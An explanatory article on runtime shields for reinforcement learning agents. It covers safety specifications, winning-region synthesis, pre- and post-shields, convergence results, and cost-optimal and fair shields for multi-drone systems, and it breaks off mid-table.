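# Runtime shields for reinforcement learning agents: design-time synthesis, its limits with many agents, and run-time alternatives

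## What a runtime shield is and how it is judged

A runtime shield is software that checks each action a learned agent proposes, and blocks or replaces the action if it could lead to a breach of a stated safety rule. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Early shielded agents mostly played computer games. Shields were later used on robots and self-driving cars, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) still describes those uses as first steps.

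### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with penalties

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step it observes the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well that step went. The agent's policy assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t, counting from 0. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

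The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. That probability depends only on the current state and action. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that crosses a grid of cells in a south-west wind. From cell 4A, the action "north" takes the drone to cell 4B with probability p and into a building at 5B with probability 1 − p. The agent does not know p at first and learns it by flying north from 4A, perhaps many times.

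Subtracting a large number from the reward whenever the drone crashes does not rule out crashes. During training it cannot prevent them, because an agent with no prior knowledge learns about the penalty by crashing. After training, other rewards can still outweigh the penalty. Suppose a delivery adds 10 to the reward, a crash subtracts 100 and staying on the ground adds 0. Flying then has a positive expected return whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 11, so an agent that maximises return will fly even when that chance is 8%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that the agent can also fail because its estimates of future reward extrapolate badly.

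Published reward functions have had this flaw. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates the returns under nine of them, including one from a racing video game. Seven give a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. Under the most cautious function, a policy would be acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

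Raising the penalty can make an agent safe, but too large a penalty lengthens training, as Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) point out in *ROSARL*. The best theoretical case for penalties is *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), which proves that in a deterministic system, under mild conditions, some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller safe wherever safety is possible, and that any larger penalty does too. But designers often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and a very large one can spoil exploration. The theorem also applies only to the controller that a perfect optimisation ends with, so it does not guarantee safety during training.

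Small experiments support this. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a penalty for hitting a wall. The car never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing when training ended. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes agents trained to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Penalties do sometimes work eventually. In one test by Koenighofer and colleagues, an unshielded drone learned to avoid a hostile drone after many collisions.

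Another approach counts safety costs separately from reward and limits them. This removes the problem of scale, but *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) notes that it gives no safety guarantee during learning.

### Stating the rule and enforcing it

With a shield, the designer takes the safety rule out of the reward and writes it down as a safety specification, a precise rule that something bad never happens. A common language for this is linear temporal logic. It starts from statements that are true or false at each step, joins them with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time. G means "at every step from now on", X means "at the next step", F means "at some later step or now", and U means "until". The rule that two robots are never in the same cell is then

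G ¬(robot 1 and robot 2 are in the same cell).

Other rules involve time. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank whose inlet valve wears out if it switches too often, so each setting has to last at least three seconds. With steps of one second, the rule for closing the valve is

G ((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that.

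Such a rule is a safety specification because every violation can be detected after a finite number of steps and nothing that happens later can undo it. For example, "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety specification because if the drone hasn't arrived after 30 minutes, it has broken the rule. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is a liveness property instead, since the drone might still arrive no matter how long it has been flying. Shields mostly enforce safety, but they can sometimes help with liveness indirectly, for example by stopping the drone from draining its battery.

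A monitor reports when a running system breaks a rule, while an enforcer changes what the system does to prevent the breach. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) show the difference on a simulated cruise control in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*. A car starts at 10 metres per second, 95 metres behind another car travelling at a constant 13.9 metres per second, and must stay more than 10 metres away from it. A faulty controller orders too much acceleration, and the gap eventually falls below 10 metres, which a monitor would report. The enforcer keeps the gap above 10 metres by delaying the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, inserting a command to cruise at 5.22 seconds, suppressing another acceleration at 9 seconds and inserting a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds.

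A shield has to check whether an action leaves some way of staying safe afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues observe that much of the older work on enforcement changes a system's behaviour only when the next event would itself break the rule. That is too late for a car heading towards a cliff, which has to start braking well before the edge.

### A map from states to allowed actions

Formally, a shield is a map σ that assigns to each state s a set σ(s) of allowed actions. If the rule must always hold, σ(s) contains exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the winning region. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. Design-time methods find it by solving a game against the environment. In the drone example, cell 4A contains no building but lies outside the winning region, because the wind can push the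 drone from there into 5B whether it flies north or east. The shield must therefore block any move that might end in 4A.

The states in this map are usually coarser than the ones the agent sees, because designers work with an abstraction, a simplified model that keeps only what matters for the specification. The drone's abstraction includes position and wind but leaves out the temperature and the delivery address. A small translation function turns each observation into a state of the abstraction. A timed rule also requires some memory. To enforce the valve rule, the shield must track how long ago the valve last switched.

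Designers can attach the map before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, usually as a mask with a yes or no for each action. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen, passes it on if σ(s) contains it, and otherwise substitutes an allowed one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes how either form can be converted into the other. The actions that a post-shield leaves unchanged form the list for a pre-shield, and a pre-shield becomes a post-shield once the designer adds a rule for replacing actions that are not on the list.

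In practice, the choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield depends mostly on the learning algorithm. Several popular algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a mask, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. The designer also decides whether to replace a blocked action with a fixed one, such as braking, or with the allowed action that the agent rates highest.

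A post-shield can confuse learning. If the agent proposes "north", the shield executes "west", and training credits the resulting reward to "north", the agent may keep proposing "north" indefinitely, which is harmless only while the shield stays in place. Training can punish the blocked proposal instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may still survive in the final policy. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training. In one of their grid worlds, where a robot shared the space with a moving opponent, the agent found the best path only when it gave the shield a ranking of three actions at each step and was not punished for corrections.

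Sometimes no action is safe enough, for instance because a disturbance that the model does not include has pushed the system out of the winning region. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows only the least risky actions.

### Permissiveness, guarantee and cost

After safety, the first measure of a shield is permissiveness, which is how much of the agents' safe behaviour it leaves open. A shield that allowed a drone only to stay on the ground would prevent every mid-air collision, but it would make the drone useless. Heck and colleagues say that a shield allows a policy if it never changes that policy's choices, and that it is fully permissive if it allows every safe policy.

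Alshiekh and colleagues call much the same requirement minimal interference, which means that the shield forbids an action only if that action could endanger safety. They proved that their shields meet this requirement, relative to what the designer knows. If a shield forbids an action, then in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action creates a real chance of a breach no matter what the agent does next. Making this type of shield more permissive therefore requires a more precise abstraction.

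When several agents act at the same time, their choices form a joint action, with one action for each agent. Könighofer and colleagues report a version of minimal interference that Ingy ElSayed-Aly and colleagues developed for this setting, in which the shield should change the actions of as few agents as possible when a joint action is unsafe. If two robots are about to enter the same cell, stopping one of them is enough, but the criterion does not specify which one.

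Low permissiveness reduces performance. When Koenighofer and colleagues gave a drone in gusty wind a shield that tolerated no risk, the drone learned to fly the long way round a building and earned a lower reward than under shields that tolerated a little risk. But some restriction can help, since shielded agents often learn faster than unshielded ones by avoiding actions that end in a crash.

The second measure is the kind of guarantee. The strongest is absolute safety, meaning that a breach never happens, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. Where that cannot be achieved, a shield may keep the probability of a breach below a threshold, or rule out a breach only for a limited number of steps. A bound on probability usually comes with a horizon, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery, because small risks accumulate. An event with a chance of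 1 in 10,000 at each step has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 10,000 steps, and over an unlimited time it is practically certain. The kind of guarantee also limits how permissive a shield can be. A shield that guarantees absolute safety can also be fully permissive, but Heck and colleagues proved that with a probability threshold, no shield can in general be both safe and fully permissive.

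The third measure is how much computation and memory a shield needs. Computing a shield before deployment can be quick, and Alshiekh and colleagues built the shields for their two grid worlds in 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Koenighofer and colleagues say that the best methods can handle billions of states, but adding agents quickly pushes the number of states past that. Ten robots on a grid of 100 cells have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible arrangements, and if each robot has five moves, each arrangement allows almost ten million joint actions. Memory use grows too, because a shield completed before deployment must store the allowed actions for every state the system might reach.

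Run-time synthesis, which computes corrections only for the current situation, avoids most of that storage but adds delay. Könighofer and colleagues describe an early method with no upper limit on its computing time, so it suited only agents that can safely stop and wait. Finally, shields differ in how much communication they need. A central shield, which tracks the state of all agents, needs data from every agent at each step, while a local shield on a single robot may need only that robot's own sensors.

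### What every guarantee depends on

Every guarantee assumes a correct model. In the water tank example, the tank holds 100 litres, the level must stay below that, and the abstraction puts the inflow at no more than 2 litres per second. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add up to six litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. From 93, the level can reach at most 99. If the real inflow were 3 litres per second, the same shield would let the tank overflow. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues does not cover that case, because their construction requires the shield to work only in environments that behave as the abstraction describes.

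A correct model is hard to get. Pranger and Könighofer list the effort of building one among the main reasons why few people in reinforcement learning use shields. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that designers seldom know the safety-relevant dynamics at all. Their experiments show that a shield can violate the specification if it is built on single best estimates of the probabilities from data. They instead use ranges that contain the true probabilities with high confidence, so the guarantee holds with that same confidence. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates its model while the agent explores. In most of the test environments, it led to about as many violations as a shield with the true model.

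The specification also has to be right, and even a simple one can be wrong. For example, a specification might require only that two robots are never in the same cell. A shield for it would still allow two robots in neighbouring cells to swap places in a single step, and they would collide head-on between the cells. To prevent this, the designer has to notice the gap and add a second rule that no two robots exchange cells in a single step.

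## Computing a shield before deployment: the single-agent method

The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues designed for learning agents grew out of a method for hardware. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to guarantee that circuits too complex to verify as a whole would still obey a few critical rules. Model checking, which proves that a finished design obeys a rule, often fails on very large designs. Reactive synthesis, which generates a design from its specification, needs a complete specification, and writing one can be as hard as building the circuit. A shield is built from the critical rules alone, without regard to the circuit's internals, so it works with any circuit.

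Bloem and colleagues use the running example of a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. They planted two bugs in a controller for this crossing. In one rare situation it switched green straight from the farm road to the highway, and for an emergency vehicle it turned only the highway red. Their tool computed a shield in a fraction of a second. In a 15-step test run, the shield changed the controller's output twice, once for each bug.

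This method assumed that circuits rarely break their rules. Once a breach became unavoidable, the shield could change the output for at most k steps in a row. If the circuit made another error within those steps, the shield kept enforcing the rules but no longer limited how often it changed the output.

The shield also had to infer the circuit's intended behavior, because a circuit does not detect that its output has been corrected. In a test with a bus arbiter, which controls access to a shared data line, the shield blocked a transfer that started too early, and the arbiter carried on as if the transfer were under way. The shield therefore tracks every state that might have been intended, so the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the rules. Bloem and colleagues tried nine sets of arbiter rules. Computing the shield took between 0.1 and 242 seconds for six of them and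 ran past the one-hour limit for the other three.

A learner often breaks rules while it explores, so its shield cannot treat breaches as rare. But the learner also observes the real state after every step, including the effect of any correction. Alshiekh and colleagues could therefore drop the guesswork and continue from whatever action the shield had executed. They also added a model of the environment, which the circuit shields lacked. Those shields allowed any input to follow any other, which suits a crossing where an emergency vehicle can appear at any moment. Under the same assumption, a water tank could go from half full to overflowing in one second, and no shield could prevent that.

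### Building the game

The construction starts by translating the specification into a safety automaton, which has a finite set of safe and unsafe states. At each step, the automaton reads the latest observation and action and moves to its next state. Any run that breaks the specification ends up in an unsafe state. For the hot-water tank, whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, the automaton has six safe states. They record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more. Closing the valve after it has been open for only one or two seconds leads to an unsafe state.

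The abstraction of the environment is a second automaton that reads the same observations and actions. It must accept every sequence that the real environment can produce. It may also accept others, which makes the shield more cautious but not less safe. The tank's abstraction divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second while it is closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities, so the shield guards against an unlikely change as strictly as against a likely one.

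The next step combines the two automata into a safety game. Each game state pairs a state from the specification automaton with one from the abstraction. For the tank, 100 level bands and six valve states give 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all breaches of the specification into one error state and all departures from the abstraction into another state, for a total of 602. In each round, the environment picks an observation, then the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the game reaches the error state.

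If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the agent wins, because otherwise the environment could win every game by violating the model. As a result, once the real tank has behaved in a way the model excludes, the shield permits every action.

### Solving the game

In some states, the shield can no longer guarantee that it will prevent a breach, even though none has occurred yet. Suppose the valve closes when the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres. It must then stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out. The level may drop below 1 litre, which the specification automaton treats as a breach. The shield therefore has to forbid closing the valve when the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres, even though no breach occurs in the first two seconds.

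An algorithm finds all such states by repeated removal. Write F for the safe states of the game and δ(g, l, a) for the state that follows g when the environment picks observation l and the agent picks action a. Then

W₀ = F

Wᵢ₊₁ = { g ∈ Wᵢ : for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ }.

Each round keeps a state only if the agent can answer every observation with an action that leads to a state still in the set. The set can only shrink and the game is finite, so eventually a round removes nothing. The remaining set W is the winning region. It is the greatest fixed point, meaning the largest set of safe states that the rule leaves unchanged. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the same computation as starting with the unsafe states and working backwards, adding every state from which the environment can force a visit to a state already on the list. The computation takes time linear in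 the size of the game graph, but the graph grows quickly, above all with the number of agents.

The shield then allows exactly the actions that stay in the winning region:

σ(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

No shield that guarantees safety in this game can allow more actions. The first round removes the states where the environment can force a breach in a single step, the second removes those where it can do so within two steps, and so on. Any action that leaves W therefore lets the environment force a breach, whatever the agent does later. Every state in W also has at least one allowed action for each observation, so an agent that picks freely among the allowed actions never gets stuck and never leaves W.

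Checking each step separately is enough only for safety specifications. If the specification requires the drone to arrive eventually, which is a liveness property, a shield that allowed every individually harmless delay would let the drone delay forever.

To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues turn the abstraction into a Markov decision process in which every successor that the abstraction allows is equally likely. After a blocked action, the environment can force a breach in the game with a finite sequence of moves. Every such sequence has a positive probability in this process, so a blocked action has a positive probability of leading to a breach.

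### A car approaching a wall

A small example illustrates the rounds. A car is d cells from a wall and has speed v, an integer from 0 to 4. At each step, the driver changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, staying within that range, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if the new speed is greater than d.

The first round removes the state (d = 0, v = 2). The lowest speed the driver can choose there is 1, and there is no cell left to move into. The state (d = 2, v = 3) survives the first round, because braking to 2 takes the car to (0, 2) without a crash. But (0, 2) is no longer in the set, so the second round removes (2, 3). This table shows which distances each round removes:

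| Speed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Smallest distance in the winning region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | none | none | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | none | none | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | none | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

A fourth round removes nothing. The last column equals (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2, the distance the car covers if it brakes at every step.

Now take the car at (5, 3). Keeping its speed would move it to (2, 3) and accelerating would move it to (1, 4). Both states are outside the winning region, so the shield blocks both actions. It allows braking, which moves the car to (3, 2), inside the region. Checking for crashes only one step ahead would have let the car keep its speed, since (2, 3) is not a crash. The car could then brake to (0, 2), again without a crash, and hit the wall one step later.

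Suppose the environment, which has had no choices so far, can now produce a gust that pushes the car one cell further whenever it moves. The shield has to keep the car safe even if a gust comes every time, so the smallest safe distance at speed 3 rises from 3 cells to 5. At (5, 3) the shield still allows braking, but the car is now at the edge of the winning region. At (6, 3) the shield no longer lets the car keep its speed, as it would without gusts.

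### What the experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents in six simulated worlds across two versions of their paper. Most of the agents used some form of Q-learning, which estimates the return Q(s, a) that follows from taking action a in state s. Tabular Q-learning stores one number for each state-action pair, and a deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network. SARSA is a similar method that learns the value of the actions its own policy takes.

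| World | Safety rules | Learning algorithm | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | No crash into a wall; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | Tabular Q-learning | 2 s |
| 15 × 9 grid | No crash into a wall or a moving opponent | Tabular Q-learning | 0.6 s |
| Car driving around a block | No crash into a wall | Deep Q-network | 2 s |
| Hot-water tank | No overflow or running dry; valve keeps each setting for 3 s | Q-learning and SARSA | Under 1 s |
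| Pac-Man maze, 18 × 5 | No collision with the ghost | Approximate Q-learning | Under 7 s |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out; do not surface without a diver while oxygen lasts | Deep Q-network | Not reported |

The shielded agents broke none of these rules, and in most of the worlds they also learned faster. In the 9 × 9 grid, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. The shielded agent and the plain unshielded agent both reached the highest reward, but the shielded agent reached it sooner. An unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached it. In the water tank, all agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones needed far fewer episodes (complete runs of the task). Alshiekh and colleagues report the largest gain in the Pac-Man maze, where the shielded agent cleared the board from the first episode on. The shield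 kept the agent away from the ghost, which is most of the difficulty in that maze.

*Seaquest* was the exception, because the shield prevented every breach of the two rules but left the score about the same. It also shows that a shield needs little information about the agent. The network received only the pixels on the screen, while the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. The car's shield used even less information. The car moved 3 pixels per step through a 480 × 480 pixel world and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees at a time, but its shield received only signals showing which sides had a wall less than 60 pixels away.

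These worlds are small, and the shield had an exact model of the two grids, so the tests show what shielding can do when modelling is easy. Koenighofer and colleagues got a similar result in a test with a hostile drone. Over five training runs, the shielded agent reached its final reward, on average, in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took, and it never collided.

However, a shield may not speed up learning. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy.

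### Updating the learner after a correction

When a post-shield replaces an action, the training algorithm has to decide which action to credit with the result. Q-learning normally updates its estimate by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the car at (5, 3) proposes to keep its speed and the shield makes it brake, so that it arrives at (3, 2). Alshiekh and colleagues always update the estimate for "brake" with the reward that followed, since braking is what happened. They update the estimate for "keep speed" with either the same reward or a punishment.

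An agent can also rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If the ranking contains no safe action, the shield picks a safe action from outside it. The algorithm can update its estimates for all the ranked actions and for the executed one, so a ranking of three gives up to four updates from a single step. This is one reason shielded agents in the grid worlds learned quickly.

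The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers the same choices for a wider range of algorithms. If the agent learns only from the executed action, its training data correctly records what happened in the environment. But this may work better for off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions their own policy did not choose, than for on-policy algorithms, which are designed to learn from their current policy's actions. Some methods learn from the executed action and also penalise the proposed one. Where actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the penalty can grow with the difference between the two.

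### Convergence

Shielding preserves a learning algorithm's convergence guarantee if two conditions hold. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a shield and a Markov decision process together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on every Markov decision process also converges on this one.

The shield must replace actions by a rule that does not change over time. Otherwise, the same proposed action in the same state would have different effects early and late in training, and the shield and environment together would no longer be a fixed process.

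The learner must also observe the shield's internal state. In the water tank, the shield lets the learner close the valve if it has been open for three seconds, but not if it has been open for only one. A learner that saw only the water level would find the results inconsistent. For a rule that doesn't depend on past events, such as "never hit a wall", the current observation is often enough.

The agent converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may be worse than the best safe policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved when the two are equally good. They study safety filters, which do the same job as post-shields but work directly on the original, often continuous, states instead of a finite abstraction. A perfect filter changes an action if and only if the action could take the system out of the largest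 set of states in which it can stay safe forever.

Let V* be the highest expected return that any safe policy achieves. The theorem states that if training finds a policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment, then that policy, run through the same filter, has a return of at least V* − ε from every state in the safe set. This is because every action the agent proposes has the effect of some safe action, and the agent can still take any safe action by proposing it. The theorem requires that training starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. In tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, Oh and colleagues saw no violations during training, and the filtered agents' final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

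This result applies to a shield only if its abstraction is precise enough to allow every action that is actually safe. For example, the tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, but the shield would prevent an agent from learning to do so even if it saved energy. The theorem also concerns only the end of training and does not guarantee that an agent gets there quickly.

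### The need for a hand-made finite model

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable because, if the safety of an action depends on the state, something has to specify which actions are safe in which states. This is a good reason not to expect guarantees without assumptions, but it does not help a designer write the model.

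TempestPy, a Python library by Pranger and Könighofer, has since made the rest of the work easier. It computes a shield from a model and a specification in a few lines of code and attaches it to standard training software. Users of their earlier tool had to extract the allowed actions from a lookup table themselves. TempestPy also generates models automatically, but only for a family of grid worlds. For other environments, the designer still has to write the model in a special modelling language and write the translation function, which must convert continuous observations into discrete ones.

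Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, remove some of this manual cutting. Ordinary linear temporal logic contains only statements that are true or false, so a designer who cares about numbers must first decide which ranges matter. In linear temporal logic modulo theories, the designer can write comparisons such as x < 10 directly, using the arithmetic of integers or real numbers. In their example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the agent answers with an integer y, under two rules:

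G ((x < 10) → X (y > 9))

G ((x ≥ 10) → (y ≤ x)).

Suppose x is 5 at one step and 10 at the next, and the agent proposes y = 11. The first rule requires y to be more than 9, and the second requires it to be at most 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only value that satisfies both.

There are infinitely many integers, so the game cannot have a separate move for each. The method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and works out which combinations the agent can still achieve after each input. In the example, inputs fall into three classes. If x is 10 or more, the agent can make both y > 9 and y ≤ x true. If x is 8 or less, it can make both false, for instance with y = 9. If x is 9, exactly one of them is true, because y ≤ 9 is the opposite of y > 9. This gives a finite game that standard tools can solve. During operation, the shield sorts each input into its class and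 looks up which combinations are allowed. If the agent's proposal does not fit, the shield calls a solver to find a number that does. The solver can also look for the allowed number closest to the proposal.

The designer can give up some permissiveness to compute the shield faster. A shield based on the whole winning region intervenes least but takes longest to compute. One that follows a single winning strategy takes less time, but it overrides any output, even a safe one, that makes different comparisons true from the strategy's output. Merging input classes also saves time, but a shield that treats every input below 10 as 9 may replace y = 2 after x = 0, even when that output breaks neither rule.

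The shields took an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce an output on 13 specifications from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for the earlier method. These tests measured computing time. Rodríguez and colleagues cite separate work for an application to a learned controller.

The method does more to address the complaint that models must be finite than the complaint that people must write them. In the example, the environment may choose any integer at any step, so there is nothing to model. To shield the water tank this way, a designer would still have to state how fast the level can change, and a wrong figure would undermine the guarantee just as it does with a finite abstraction. The method also requires a class of arithmetic in which a solver can always decide the questions that arise. Könighofer and colleagues point out that no algorithm can compute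 the most permissive enforcer for every system that combines continuous motion with sudden switches.

Numbers in the specification also make it easier to write rules that no shield can enforce. If the second rule in the example required y < x instead of y ≤ x, an input of 5 followed by 10 would require an integer above 9 and below 10, so the winning region would be empty. With real numbers, the agent could still answer 9.5. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses how to explain to designers why such a specification has no shield.

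## One central shield for a team of drones

Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues (2019) say that their paper, *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems*, is the first to construct shields automatically for several agents at once. Their main example is a simulated warehouse where three drones carry packages from two rows of shelves to a loading area and sometimes visit a charging station. A human operator or a planning program assigns the tasks. The shield checks each assignment and, if it could lead the drones to break a rule, sends a different one to the software that computes the flight paths.

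Only one drone at a time may enter the shelves, use the charging station or drop off packages. The drones must also keep a minimum distance from each other, and none may run out of power away from the charging station. Each drone chooses from 17 precomputed trajectories, so the designers could calculate how close any two trajectories come to each other, which reduces the distance rule to a list of forbidden pairs.

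This central shield can override any of the drones. It protects agents whether they follow a hand-written program, a person's direct commands or learned behaviour. But the experiments involved no learning, and *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) says that the method does not carry over directly to agents that learn.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that the setting is very restricted. In their view, the specification lists valid actions instead of safe states, so the shield overrides forbidden actions without reasoning about how the system moves. This is partly right. The shield does look ahead, because it is computed from a winning region, but the game contains no model of the environment apart from the specification. If momentum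 or wind matters, the designer has to write it into the specification.

### Choosing which drone to override

With several agents, a shield can often repair an unsafe joint action in more than one way. Suppose the planner sends drones A and B into the same row of shelves, and A's path also passes too close to C's. Any of the drones can safely hover instead. The shield could make A hover, which resolves both conflicts, or let A go ahead and make both B and C hover. Making only B or only C hover would leave A in conflict with the other.

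Bharadwaj and colleagues call {A} and {B, C} the minimal correcting sets of this fault. A set of agents is a minimal correcting set if the shield can make the joint action safe by changing the actions of exactly those agents, but not by changing the actions of only some of them. {B, C} therefore qualifies even though {A} is smaller, while {A, B} does not, because changing A's action alone is enough.

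To choose between the sets, the shield needs an interference cost, a number for each pair of proposed and executed joint actions. The cost is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest a Boolean cost, which is 1 for any change, and a counting cost, which is the number of agents overridden. The designer can also give the agents different weights. In the example, the costs are:

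| Drones overridden | Boolean cost | Counting cost | Weighted cost (A = 3, B = 1, C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The Boolean cost is the same for all of these corrections. The counting cost is lowest when the shield stops A, and the weighted cost is lowest when it stops B and C. In the warehouse, Bharadwaj and colleagues gave an orange drone a higher weight than the other two, so that the shield would leave it alone where possible. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains that such weights are useful because a shield that only minimises interference treats every intervention as equally important. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (2025) considers both the operator's cost of enforcing a rule and the users' cost of complying with it.

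A correction can last several steps, so the shield adds up the cost over a deviation period, an unbroken run of steps in which it changes something. It minimises the total in the worst case. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate this with two agents on a grid that has one charging cell. The agents may never occupy the same cell, and neither may enter the charging cell immediately after the other has left it:

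G (agent 1 charging → X ¬(agent 2 charging)),

and the same with the agents exchanged. In one run, the shield first held agent 2 back to prevent a collision in the charging cell. At the next step, it moved agent 1 out and made agent 2 wait once more, because of the rule above. Overriding agent 1 cost more than overriding agent 2. But if the shield had only held agent 2 back, it would have had to continue for as long as agent 1 stayed and agent 2 kept trying to enter.

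Such a shield plans only to the end of the current deviation period. It might choose a small correction that soon leads to a serious conflict, so the method suits systems where faults are rare.

Minimising the shield's worst-case cost also requires a limit on how long a fault can last. If agents could propose unsafe actions forever, that cost could be infinite for every shield, leaving no basis for choosing between them. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore assume at most b consecutive faults. They argue that this is often realistic because agents developed separately for their own goals conflict only during brief encounters. The game includes a counter for consecutive faults. If the count exceeds b, the shield no longer has to minimise cost, but it still chooses only safe actions. A wrong value of b can therefore make the shield interfere more, but it doesn't make the shield unsafe.

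### Fair shielding

If the conflict between A, B and C keeps recurring, a shield that minimises the counting cost will stop A every time, and A may never deliver anything. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore define a fair shield. Some faults have one minimal correcting set that includes a given agent and another that does not. If infinitely many of these faults occur, a fair shield must leave that agent's action unchanged at infinitely many of them.

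In the example, each drone belongs to exactly one of the two sets, so every recurrence of the conflict counts for all three. A shield that always stops A, or always stops B and C, is unfair to the drones it stops, while one that alternates between the two corrections is fair.

This condition is weak in practice because no finite run can violate it. A shield could stop A a million times before letting it through once and still be fair. A rule that rotated priority among the drones would limit how many times in a row a drone could be stopped. The condition also does not protect an agent that belongs to every minimal correcting set. For example, if a drone is about to run out of power away from the charging station, changing the other drones' actions may not help.

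A cost-optimal shield can be unfair. If conflicts keep recurring, a shield that always spares the orange drone is unfair to the others. Bharadwaj and colleagues give separate procedures for cost-optimal and fair shields. The procedure for fair ones adds two flags per agent to the game, which record whether the shield could have spared that agent and whether it did. The experiments cover only cost-optimal shields, so they do not show how much time fairness adds. *Fairness Shields* (2024) addresses a different problem, biased decisions about people.

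### How long the computation took

Bharadwaj and colleagues first solve a safety game to find the permissive strategy, which contains every correction that keeps the system safe without interfering unnecessarily. They then build the shield from the corrections with the lowest worst-case cost. The table gives their results on a computer with an Intel i5 processor and 8 GB of memory.

| Problem | Bound b | Reachable game states | Permissive strategy | Cost-optimal strategy |
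|---|---|---|---|---|
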